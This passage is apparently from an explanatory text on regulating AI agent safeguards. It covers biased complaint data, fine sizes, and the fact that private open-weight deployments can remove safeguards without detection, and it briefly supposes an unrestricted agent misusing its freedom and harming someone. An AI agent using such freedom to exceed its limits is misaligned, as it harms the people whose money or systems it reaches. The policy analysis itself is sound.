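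Users' complaints are also a biased guide to a restriction's overall effect, because people notice when a safeguard stops their work but not when it prevents an attack. A developer that loosens a safeguard after complaints should therefore repeat its tests of r as well as count the false alarms.

### Penalties for removing a restriction

A fine can deter an operator with money to lose from removing a restriction, even though no penalty would deter its agent from misusing the freedom. If the restriction costs $30 per task, removing it would save the operator $300,000 over 10,000 tasks. The fine would have to be at least $6 million if the authorities discovered one removal in twenty, but $300,000 would be enough if the developer's records revealed every removal.

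Such records exist only when the agent runs on a service that keeps them. Someone who runs an open-weight model privately can remove its safeguards without anyone knowing. A penalty aimed only at users of commercial services would give those users another reason to switch to such a model. The authorities may learn of the removal after the agent harms somebody, but by then the operator may be hard to identify or unable to pay.

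The law would also have to define the offence carefully. A ban on using any model without safeguards would have covered Hugging Face's investigators. A narrower rule could penalize operators who remove limits from agents with access to other people's money or systems, whichever model they use. Under that rule, a retailer who lifted the payment limit to save time would risk a fine, but investigators who analysed an attack inside a sealed sandbox would not.
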